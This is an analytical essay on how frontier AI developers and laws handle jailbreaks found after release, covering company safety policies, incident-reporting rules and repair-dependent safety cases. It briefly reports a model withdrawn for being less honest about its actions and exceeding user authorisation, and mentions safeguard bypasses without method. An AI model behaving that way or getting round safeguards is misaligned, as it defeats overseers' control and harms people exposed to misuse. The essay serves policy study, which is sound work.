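Developers have been slower to adopt the planning steps in the proposal. Under these, they would decide in advance which events would trigger a restriction and who could order one, and would agree with business customers beforehand that such restrictions were allowed. A list of verified customers, prepared in advance, might have let some people keep using Fable 5 when Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026.

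The authors recognised that a shutdown could break customers' products and send those customers to a less careful competitor. They suggested that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives might be needed to make developers willing to act. Their plan applies only to hosted models.

### Three company policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy for managing severe risks. All three policies focus more on the decision to release a model than on what happens when someone later breaks its safeguards.

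| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must safeguards be good enough before release? | Anthropic promises a minimum level of protection against chemical and biological weapons, and executives judge the overall risk | Yes, at the "High" capability level or above | Yes, once a model reaches a capability level that the policy covers |
| What leads to a new assessment? | The calendar, or a significantly more capable model | In practice, a new or updated model | A material rise in capability; incidents may also lead to one |
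| Is there a deadline for fixing a jailbreak? | No | No | No |
| When must the company withdraw a released model? | No fixed rule | No fixed rule | No fixed rule |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the clearest procedure for release. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. If a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case, and an internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before the public can use the model. The company can count "jailbreak detection and patching" among the safeguards it assesses, so its argument for release may rely on repairs made after release.

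The procedure is looser after release. Google DeepMind says it "may" update its risk assessments, safety cases and safeguards in response to incidents and other monitoring. If staff materially change a safety case, the governance body reviews it. But a new jailbreak doesn't automatically require staff to reopen the safety case, and the policy sets no deadline for doing so.

A new version of a model gets a full capability assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the original reasons for accepting the model's risks. This rule makes sense for deciding when to repeat capability tests, but it is less suited to jailbreaks, because a model can become more dangerous without changing if someone finds a way past its safeguards.

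Google DeepMind can also conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if a competitor's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. The same reasoning could make fixing a safeguard seem less urgent, although a jailbreak would still give an attacker the same help. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes the latest version of the framework as an improvement but criticizes it for still relying on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

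Anthropic's policy has changed more. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model that had crossed a capability threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. If it couldn't do so immediately, it promised to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its safeguards are hard to bypass reliably, but Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting all of the industry recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

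One of the remaining promises comes close to a continuing duty to repair safeguards. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says it will keep classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. If attackers learned to get past the current classifiers easily, Anthropic would have to improve them to keep that promise. But Anthropic sets no deadline for doing so and says it can't guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting.

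The policy's table of capability thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, so Anthropic was not responding to a crossed threshold in this policy when it built Fable 5's cyber safeguards and repaired them in June.

Anthropic promises to delay development and release in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. These promises apply only to models that can automate AI research to a very high degree. In other cases, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause, which leaves the decision to the company.

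Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models, their safeguards and the risk that remains. If its practices depart from what it described, it must disclose noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. For example, suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 1 July that covers events up to 1 June, the longest gap the policy allows. If it weakens a classifier on 2 June, it might not have to disclose the change until the following January.

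Anthropic can disclose changes much faster than its policy requires, as it did when it announced August's looser biology classifier on its website. But under the policy alone, readers could wait seven months to learn about a similar change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account of itself. It also warns that competitors may use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, though it considers honesty about constraints better than promises a company won't keep.

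### Who approves OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI says it won't release a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks (quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). A model at the higher Critical level also needs safeguards during development.

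OpenAI staff set out the evidence in two documents. A Capabilities Report covers what the model can do, and a Safeguards Report explains how the protections work and how well they performed in tests. According to AI News, the internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the Safeguards Report and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders. The leaders then decide whether to release the model.

Applying OpenAI's standard takes considerable judgment. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risks, even though the AI Security Institute expected to find more universal jailbreaks. OpenAI reasoned that an attacker would have to complete a chain of steps and would face further barriers along the way. That may be right, but it means a model can meet the standard even when testers expect to break its safeguards again.

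OpenAI introduced this version of the policy in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and said it had strengthened the requirements for minimising risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon afterwards, objects that the policy doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Without a required level of confidence, outsiders can't easily tell whether a new jailbreak has made an approved safeguard inadequate.

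OpenAI decided to revise the policy in summer 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the policy, which dates mostly from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the policy's critical levels. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the company's wider safety work to the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities. OpenAI had not yet switched to a new policy on 1 September, when it designated Astra as Critical and referred readers to the April 2025 version.

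The August announcement did include one specific time target. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI designed its new monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The system monitors the models themselves for dangerous behaviour. An equivalent target for jailbreaks would be useful, although the safeguard would still need to be repaired after the alert.

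### How public documents keep up

A system card describes a model and its safeguards at launch, so it becomes less accurate as the developer changes either. OpenAI put a change log at the top of the GPT-5.6 card and labels some later additions with a date.

On 3 August 2026, for example, OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a model it trained to find new attacks by practising against other models. GPT-Red is particularly good at prompt injection, and OpenAI used it to test how often its attacks succeeded against the GPT-5.6 models. The update gave readers new evidence about models already in use but didn't show whether OpenAI had changed a safeguard since July.

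Three days later OpenAI released new versions of two of the models, Sol and Luna, for ordinary chats. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update to the July card, explains that people using ChatGPT Work and Codex, the company's programming tool, would stay on the July versions. "GPT-5.6 Sol" could therefore mean either of two models, depending on the product, so anyone who reported a jailbreak in Sol that month would have needed to say which one they had used.

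OpenAI tested the new versions' capabilities again and gave them the same High ratings in biology and cybersecurity. It then applied the same safeguards as in July. Reusing safeguards is reasonable if the new model is similar, and OpenAI found that the August models resisted jailbreaks about as well as their recent predecessors. But it ran that test without the classifiers and other outer protections, so the result doesn't show how well the July safeguards worked with the August models.

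If the August release reused the July design exactly, the new Luna still lacked the internal-activity classifiers that protected Sol.

Some of the August models' own refusals were weaker than those of the chat model they replaced. On a set of difficult requests for prohibited sexual content, the new Sol answered acceptably 91.4% of the time, compared with 97.0% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI said an additional safeguard outside the model was meant to stop graphic material from reaching users. This change in how much each layer had to block is not apparent from the sentence about reusing the July safeguards.

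An update like this is much more informative than publishing nothing. A fuller record would also list each important change to a safeguard, its date, and the results of attacks on the new version. Developers could leave out the details of the jailbreak and still show whether they were keeping their promise to repair and retest.

### How the policies score on monitoring and mitigation

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% overall and 21% for the group of criteria on how a company reduces risks and checks over time that its measures still work.

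The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% on monitoring and mitigation, more than double the typical score, if it matched the strongest commitment any competitor had made on each criterion.

To score well with Stelling and colleagues, a company has to set a measurable level of protection in advance, not just list its safeguards, and pause development or release if it can't reach that level. A hypothetical rule might require that expert testers need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak. If testers later found one in ten hours, the company would have to improve the safeguards or restrict access. The researchers also point out that attackers' methods can improve while a model stays the same, so a company needs to keep checking its safeguards after release.

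Many policies avoid such rules by using phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". This flexibility is useful when nobody knows what the next attack will look like, but it makes it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do or to show afterwards that it broke a promise.

The scores measure written commitments, so a company could repair jailbreaks quickly and still score poorly. The monitoring and mitigation group also includes measures against the theft of model weights, so 21% is an imprecise score for hardening after release. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revised their policies since the study, but neither added a deadline for fixing jailbreaks.

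### The duties in law

Two laws already give these company policies some legal force. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework, according to the text METR quotes.

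The laws set deadlines mainly for reporting harm. The table gives the rules as lawmakers or regulators adopted them.

| Rule | When a developer must report | What can make it fix a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days after learning that its model was involved in a serious incident, depending on the harm | The European Commission can request new safeguards, restrictions or withdrawal |
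| California's SB 53 | Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The developer's own framework, if it contains a clear promise |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Within 72 hours of a safety incident | No deadline for repairs |

Under the EU Code, a developer must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within 10, and other serious harm to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment within 15. These limits apply to the first report, so an investigation can continue afterwards.

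The Code also covers dangers that haven't yet caused harm. A developer must update its report on a model if it has reason to believe its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. A universal jailbreak that defeats the main safeguards could meet that condition before anyone misuses it. For its most capable models, the developer must generally send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

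A developer that reports that its safeguards no longer work would also have to explain how it is meeting its duty to reduce the risk, although updating the report doesn't in itself close a jailbreak. If the explanation is inadequate, the Act allows the Commission to request additional safeguards, ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine it if it doesn't comply. These powers took effect in August 2026 under the Act's original timetable.

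California relies more on disclosure. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A small change to a classifier would probably not count as a new version of the model, even if it made misuse much easier or harder. If the developer materially changes its safety framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

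SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. If a company promised to fix every universal jailbreak within seven days but took a month, California could have good grounds to act. The same delay might be compatible with the company's framework if it had promised only to update its safeguards "as appropriate". The law can therefore discourage companies from making precise promises, because those are the easiest to enforce.

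In May, OpenAI (2026) responded to the new rules with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its safety work. The new document has sections on detecting, investigating and mitigating serious incidents, and on reporting them to outsiders. OpenAI can use these sections to describe its response procedures publicly, as the proposal for deployment corrections had recommended three years earlier.

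### Voluntary commitments in the United States

On 2 June 2026, the US president signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. Anthropic says it worked with the government on the approach behind the order. At the end of June, when the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, Anthropic announced its own commitments, some of which go further than the legal duties on jailbreaks.

Anthropic promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify the government, even when the jailbreaks haven't caused harm. It will also share the safeguards it builds in response, so officials can test them independently. This could help with the problem seen with GPT-5.5, when the AI Security Institute couldn't confirm that the final safeguards worked.

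For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give government testers early access to both the model and its safeguards. It also promised staff and computing power to support the testing, and agreed to take part in a government clearinghouse created under the order to handle software vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse could help get a flaw patched after a jailbreak has revealed it.

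These commitments are voluntary, and "quickly" could mean hours or weeks. Anthropic has promised immediate mitigation only for the most severe jailbreaks. It has called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

### A duty to fix or a duty to report

The EU's rules come closest to a legal duty to fix a weakness in a released model, because a developer has to keep reducing large-scale risks and the Commission can request specific action. California can enforce a repair only if the developer has promised one. The incident deadlines in Europe, California and New York are for reporting, so a developer could meet them while a jailbreak still worked. The company policies require adequate safeguards more firmly before release than afterwards.

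Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 shows how much these policies and laws leave to the developer. Nobody reported any harm from it, so it would probably not have counted as a serious incident in Europe or a critical safety incident in California. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that could have required a repair, and the company only later promised to notify the government about significant jailbreaks.

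The US government used export controls to press for changes, and Britain's regulator had to rely on rules for online platforms to do the same with Grok. Neither was using a law that sets a deadline for developers to repair a broken safeguard.

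## Whether planned fixes can support a safety case

Without required deadlines for repairs, outsiders can rely on little besides the developer's own safety case for assurance that fixes will come in time. How much evidence that case needs depends on whether the fixes are an extra precaution or the reason the model is safe enough to release.

### Two arguments that look alike

A developer can use future fixes in a safety case in two ways. In the launch-day argument, the safeguards in place at release keep the risk acceptable by themselves, and later fixes reduce it further. In the repair-dependent argument, the risk is acceptable only if the developer delivers the fixes and they work.

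Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1% chance per year that someone uses its model to cause a catastrophe. It estimates the chance at 0.6% if nobody changes the safeguards after launch, and at 0.3% with regular repairs. This developer can argue at launch that the risk is acceptable without counting on repairs, and a month of slow repairs would only reduce its safety margin. A second developer estimates 4% without repairs and 0.8% with them. Both can truthfully write that the risk is below 1% and that they will keep improving their safeguards. A reader can tell the two cases apart by crossing out every planned fix and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

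The estimate without repairs has to allow for attackers who keep learning. Withstanding a few weeks of testing isn't enough, because the model may be on sale for a year. This makes the launch-day argument difficult for the most capable hosted models, since OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model. The argument works best for a model that could do little damage with its safeguards removed. OpenAI tried to show that this was true of gpt-oss before it published the weights.

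Developers rarely state which argument they are making. In its 2025 forecast of how often public jailbreaks would be available, Anthropic assumed quick repairs, so its case depended at least partly on them. The example case by Clymer and colleagues combines the two arguments, since it sets a risk threshold for release and relies on corrections within a month.

Buhl and colleagues call a system "safe enough" if it does not pose unacceptable risk. A safety case that relies on planned fixes can in principle meet that standard, just as people accept riding in lifts that would become dangerous without maintenance. But a lift's owner can show inspectors a maintenance record, and a developer that relies on fixes needs comparable evidence.

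### The premises of the repair-dependent argument

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The developer will notice a bypass.
2. A fix will be live before an attacker can complete serious harm.
3. The fix will also block related attacks.
4. If the developer can't fix the bypass, it will restrict or withdraw the model.

If all four hold, no bypass stays usable long enough to push the risk above the limit. Detecting bypasses matters more than fixing them successfully, because a developer can take the model offline if a fix fails but can't respond to a bypass it hasn't noticed.

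Suppose, for illustration, that each premise holds 90% of the time, independently of the others. The developer then deals with a given bypass in time with probability 0.9 × (0.81 + 0.19 × 0.9), or about 88%. Here 0.81 is the chance that the fix is both quick and broad enough, and 0.19 × 0.9 is the chance that the fix fails but withdrawal makes up for it. If ten bypasses appear in a year, the chance of dealing with all ten in time is about 29%. Perfect repairs would raise that only to 35%, whereas improving detection from 90% to 99% would raise it to 75%.

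### Noticing the bypass

The best support for the first premise is that serious misuse usually takes many steps and leaves traces. Anthropic's monitoring eventually caught the spies who used Claude. Ibrahim Habli, a safety engineer at the University of York, makes the more general point in his slides *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* that, according to almost all theories of safety, accidents are rarely total surprises. The information exists, but it is hard to find, complicated to analyse or low on someone's list of priorities.

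An effective jailbreak evades the classifiers, so the most dangerous bypasses may trigger the fewest alerts. A month with few alerts could mean that nobody has found a bypass, or that someone has found one the classifiers don't detect. Some business customers also have their conversations deleted immediately, so the developer can't search them later.

A developer can answer part of this objection by having outside testers attack its service with jailbreaks that the monitoring staff have never seen, then counting how many the monitoring catches. If the monitoring really missed one attack in ten, it would still catch 30 in a row about 4% of the time, so 30 straight catches are reasonable evidence that it misses fewer than that. Showing that it misses fewer than one in a hundred would take about 300 straight catches. Even then, the result applies to attackers who behave like the testers, and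 a patient criminal may behave differently.

### Fixing it before the harm is done

For attacks that take months, the second premise is plausible, because a developer can often retrain a classifier within days.

The strongest objection to relying on planned fixes comes from OpenAI's own rules. The company's Preparedness Framework, revised in 2025, lists five criteria for the dangers OpenAI tracks most closely. One is that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning it happens at once or can't be undone. Biological, chemical and cyber capabilities all met the criteria. A fix that arrives after the harm begins is too late to stop an instantaneous harm and can't reverse an irremediable one.

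The usual reply is that a developer can interrupt an attack without repairing anything. OpenAI now does this internally. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), when monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This default is important because it means staff pause the activity even when they are unsure whether the alert is real. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

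That rule covers training and testing, where a mistaken pause inconveniences OpenAI's researchers. On a public service, the same rule would sometimes cut off a hospital or a company in the middle of its work. Suspending one account on suspicion is still acceptable, so the reply works where the developer can tell which account is attacking. Suspension doesn't help if the attacker needs only one answer. A developer should therefore make a separate argument for each kind of harm, and rely on later repairs only where an attack takes much longer than the response. The safeguards in place at launch have to be sufficient against faster attacks.

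### Covering related attacks

Peng and colleagues' rapid-response experiment is the best support for the third premise, but nobody in the experiment was trying to beat the retrained classifier. Mindgard says it got past two rounds of OpenAI's image fixes with small changes to its prompt.

Repairs can also undermine the safety case. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) explains that a change made after release may invalidate existing evidence, so developers have to analyse its effect on the whole case. When a developer retrains a classifier, for example, the earlier red-teaming results describe the previous version of the system. A developer that makes fixes every week can end up with very little evidence about the current version, even after extensive testing of older ones.

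The best way to check each repair is to replay the old attacks and ask the people who found the bypass to try again. Developers can automate the replay, but the second test needs skilled people and time, and developers under pressure may skip it. Without it, the safety case supports only the claim that they have blocked the reported attack.

### Withdrawing the model

Some evidence suggests that developers will give up revenue for safety. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests found it less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorised, as Zvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. METR found in an early comparison of three companies' policies that all three set conditions for halting deployment if safeguards were insufficient.

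GPT-6.1 Astra had no public users, though, so cancelling it disrupted no customer's product. It was also held back because of its own behaviour rather than misuse. Fable 5 is the closer precedent, but the US government revoked public access in that case, as Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* points out. Written policies offer limited reassurance because companies can rewrite them. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls Anthropic's current policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

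Competition makes withdrawal harder. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that pausing training of its most capable models hurt its competitive position, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A company that withdrew a model it had already sold to thousands of businesses would lose more than OpenAI did by pausing.

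Developers can reply that they seldom need to withdraw a whole model. Turning off advanced cyber help for unvetted users costs a company much less than taking the model offline, so the company is more likely to do it. That is a good reason to build such switches before launch. But the premise that the developer will use them would be far more convincing if it set the conditions in advance and gave the decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on sales.

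### Safety cases that change with the system

Some safety engineers would object to the repair-dependent argument regardless of its premises, because a safety case is traditionally finished before a system enters service. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), a set of slides by researchers working at NASA, explains that under this tradition, if engineers have to update the argument after the system has been in operation, it was invalid to begin with.

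The objection is right about some updates. If a developer claims that no universal jailbreak exists and someone finds one, the original claim was false. But a developer could instead claim that it will detect and close new jailbreaks within a stated time. A new jailbreak would refute that claim only if the developer failed to detect and close it in time. Ewen Denney, who co-wrote the slides, argues that a safety case should be "an active document you use to govern your activities", as quoted in NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020).

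*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) develops the idea using an example from aviation. Habli's slides, which draw on that work, describe a repeating cycle of four activities. Engineers identify the weakest points in the argument and choose something measurable for each. They monitor those measurements while the system operates, analyse what the results mean for their confidence in each claim, and respond by changing the system, the argument or both.

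The engineers write some of the responses in advance as rules. One rule in the slides removes part of an argument when air traffic no longer fits the assumption that part depends on. Another creates an urgent task for an engineer when confidence in a claim falls below a set level. Habli also shows pages from a Boeing 757 checklist before and after pilots added their own notes. People who use a system adapt it, so a safety case that describes only the official procedure becomes inaccurate even if the manufacturer changes nothing.

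*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) connects measurements taken during operation to the risk model behind a safety case. An unfavorable measurement then changes the estimated risk as well as alerting someone.

Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues applied these ideas to advanced AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (December 2024). They propose a partly automated system for writing a safety case and revising it over time, and demonstrate it on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. The system combines two methods from self-driving cars. Consistency checks compare the argument with the current state of the AI system, and safety performance indicators track whether the claims still hold. When an indicator crosses its limit, the claims that depend on it are reviewed.

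In a simple consistency check, software flags a mismatch if the safety case cites tests of a classifier's fourth version but the fifth is running. Such a check would have been useful in August 2026, when two different models were called GPT-5.6 Sol. Cârlan and colleagues still consider it paramount that the initial argument is correct, especially for the most severe risks, so their method doesn't excuse a weak case at launch.

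### An indicator and its limit

Safety performance indicators come from UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products. An indicator is a measurement with a limit, attached to a particular claim. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) stress in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that crossing the limit means the claim is false, though a claim can be false even while its indicator stays within the limit.

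Lagging indicators, such as the number of crashes, measure harm after it has happened. Leading indicators are earlier signs of trouble, such as a car's emergency systems activating unexpectedly. UL 4600 doesn't allow a manufacturer to rely on lagging indicators alone. By that standard, a developer that waits for victims or journalists to report misuse finds out too late.

Here is how an indicator might work for a chatbot's biology safeguards, using invented numbers. The developer believes a novice would need 60 answers to make a weapon and could use about three a day. It claims that nobody can get more than 20 of those answers through one jailbreak before it stops working.

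To check the claim, the developer runs a drill twice a month. An outside tester receives a jailbreak that the monitoring staff haven't seen and uses it on the public service to ask questions from an agreed list, at a novice's pace. The indicator is the number of useful answers the tester gets before the jailbreak stops working.

| Answers in the drill | State of the claim | Response |
|---|---|---|
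| 0 to 15 | Holds | Record the result |
| 16 to 20 | Holds narrowly | Improve detection within a week and repeat the drill |
| More than 20 | False | Limit advanced biology help to vetted users the same day, then repair and retest |
| Still more than 20 after 30 days | False, and repairs have failed | Keep the restriction until outside reviewers accept a new safety case |

Suppose the first four drills produce 8, 11, 14 and 27 answers. The first three pass, but the trend suggests that detection is getting slower. The fourth crosses the limit, so the developer restricts access that day, before it knows what went wrong. Without a limit, it might have spent the next week debating whether 27 was an unlucky result.

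The limit is a third of the answers the attacker needs because people can save answers between jailbreaks. Three successive jailbreaks that yield 20 answers each would be enough to finish the project, so the developer also needs an indicator of how many usable jailbreaks appear.

Ratiu and colleagues list close equivalents of these responses for cars: lowering a vehicle's speed, restricting where it can drive and, in an extreme case, grounding the whole fleet. They acknowledge that their argument could fail, because the response might come too late to prevent losses and nobody can guarantee beforehand that a leading indicator will give enough warning. They therefore propose a second set of indicators to monitor the first. For example, if the chatbot's developer discovered real misuse while every drill was passing, it would know that the drills were testing the wrong thing and would have to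 redesign them.

### Two recent proposals about AI safety cases

Safety engineers have begun to criticise how AI researchers use their methods. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that safety cases for advanced AI mostly justify a model at release, whereas an engineering safety case runs from the start of development until the system is retired. They point to aircraft, which are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not simply because test planes didn't crash.

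The criticism applies to hardening safeguards after release. If a developer trains a dangerous capability into a model, finds at launch that its filters let harmful content through, and then promises to patch them, it has left out the earlier part of the argument. It should also explain why it couldn't have removed some of the dangerous material from the training data, or built a model whose refusals were harder to get around.

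Feakins and colleagues would also require a named risk owner, a person or body that decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. British safety law uses a test for that decision called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The owner may stop reducing a risk only when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under this test, even a developer with a sound launch-day argument couldn't postpone a cheap fix just because the total risk was under its limit.

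Feakins and colleagues' description of the field is a little harsh, because Clymer and colleagues' example makes continued testing and correction central to its argument. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that AI safety cases include monitoring after release, but think they cover it too thinly. They also warn of "paper safety", a term from the official inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft. It describes safety cases that merely confirm what an organisation already wants to do. Frequent updates don't prevent this, because a developer could revise its case every week and conclude each time that the model is still safe.

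OpenAI has proposed safety cases for models undergoing reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The model's behaviour can change from day to day during this stage, even faster than a released product's. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), the company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training of a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that is hard to analyse as rigorously as an aircraft's.

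Some of the details would suit a released model. Several senior managers would review the case, and each could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. In their performance reviews, the managers responsible would answer for the case and any incident. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically. OpenAI also recommends keeping tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

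However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before it reaches the public. Both reviews happen before release, so neither covers a jailbreak found three months later, when a safety case that depends on repairs most needs an automatic pause.

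### The Boeing 737 MAX

In one well-documented case, aviation regulators let a product stay in use while its manufacturer prepared a fix. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused the plane's flight-control software, called MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the failure. The planes kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

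In December the FAA estimated that without a fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, according to the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published in September 2020. The FAA nevertheless allowed flights to continue. On 10 March 2019, before the new software was ready, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, after many other countries had done so, and didn't clear it to fly again until November 2020.

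The decision to keep flying was a repair-dependent argument. Even when the wait for a fix is short, such an argument depends on the temporary protection in place until then. The estimate of fifteen crashes over several decades works out to roughly one every two or three years for a full fleet. With only a few hundred of the planes in service, the expected number of crashes in the few months before the fix would have looked small. But according to the House committee, the estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly within ten seconds, amid a confusing series of alarms. The Ethiopian pilots did cut power to the system at first, as the instructions directed, and still couldn't regain control.

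The history also shows that people can have information about a problem and not treat it as urgent. The Lion Air plane had suffered the same failure on its previous flight, and that crew managed to land. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the crew's report left out important details, and the plane took off again the next morning. Boeing had learned in 2017 that a warning meant to tell pilots when two sensors disagreed didn't work on most 737 MAX planes, but decided the fix could wait for a software update planned for 2020.

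The comparison with aviation fails in several ways, some of which favour AI developers. A developer can change a hosted model within hours, without recalling machines or retraining pilots. It can also switch off one dangerous feature and leave the rest running, whereas grounding a plane takes the whole plane out of service.

Other differences make the AI case harder. A published jailbreak attracts users, who can look for new weaknesses as soon as the developer closes one, whereas a sensor doesn't fail more often because people have read about it. Misuse of a model, unlike an airliner crash, can also stay hidden for months, so a developer might never get the kind of signal that led regulators to ground the 737 MAX. Finally, aviation had a regulator with a clear power to stop flights, although even that regulator waited for a second crash. The US government had to use export controls when it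 wanted Fable 5 offline.

Because the FAA had an estimate of 15 crashes, it could have compared that number with a limit fixed in advance and grounded the fleet in December. An AI developer that relies on later fixes should do the same calculation before release, including the risk between finding a flaw and fixing it.

### Who should bear the cost of learning

Developers defend early release partly by arguing that it makes models safer. OpenAI's page *Safety at every step* lists real-world feedback as the last of three stages, after teaching and testing a model. No group of testers can reproduce what millions of people will try, or find every harmless request that the safeguards block.

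Some of the industry's critics accept this premise and draw the opposite conclusion. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi agrees that no team, however skilled, can draw out a model's full capabilities or risks as internet users inevitably will after release. He concludes that developers should set their thresholds with a margin of safety. In *From Crisis to Control* (2024), Kevin Neilon of the think tank Rethink Priorities similarly warns that tests before release may significantly underestimate what a model can do. He recommends that developers decide beforehand which events will trigger a response and write a playbook for staff to follow.

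The disagreement is mainly about who is harmed while the developer learns. The developer gains revenue and knowledge from an early release. If the safeguards fail, the harm falls on others who never agreed to take part, such as a company whose network is attacked or a person whose face appears in a fake video. Customers can at least weigh the benefits against the risks to themselves, but most potential victims of a biological or cyber attack aren't customers.

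Supporters of early release can answer that delay also causes harm. Defenders go without a tool that finds flaws in their software, and if another company releases a similar model with weaker safeguards, the public bears the risk anyway. This is a serious argument for releasing a model with large benefits. But it concerns what society gains from the model, not how strong the safeguards are at launch, so a developer should present it openly as a reason to accept a higher risk.

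Developers can also learn much of what they need without exposing the public to the model. Anthropic's 2025 contest let anyone attack its classifiers on a demonstration system, and the universal jailbreak found there harmed nobody. A developer could go further by deploying its next model's safeguards on an older, less capable model several weeks early and paying people to break them. This would miss some weaknesses, since criminals might keep their discoveries to themselves until the stronger model arrived, but the developer would still do some of its learning while mistakes would cause less harm.

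The case for learning from release is strongest when the safety case already holds at launch without later fixes, because the public can then tolerate the failures that developers learn from. If the risk is acceptable only with those fixes, the first failure may be catastrophic.

### What a repair-dependent case would have to state

A developer that still wants to rely on later fixes would have to give reviewers enough detail to check whether it is doing what its safety case requires.

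A safety case that relies on planned fixes would need a response deadline for each kind of attack, shorter than the time the attack takes. The developer should give a maximum response time as well as an average, since a few slow repairs can account for most of the risk. Missing the deadline should have an automatic consequence. For example, if a biology jailbreak still works after three days, the developer might restrict advanced biology help to vetted users until the fix is ready.

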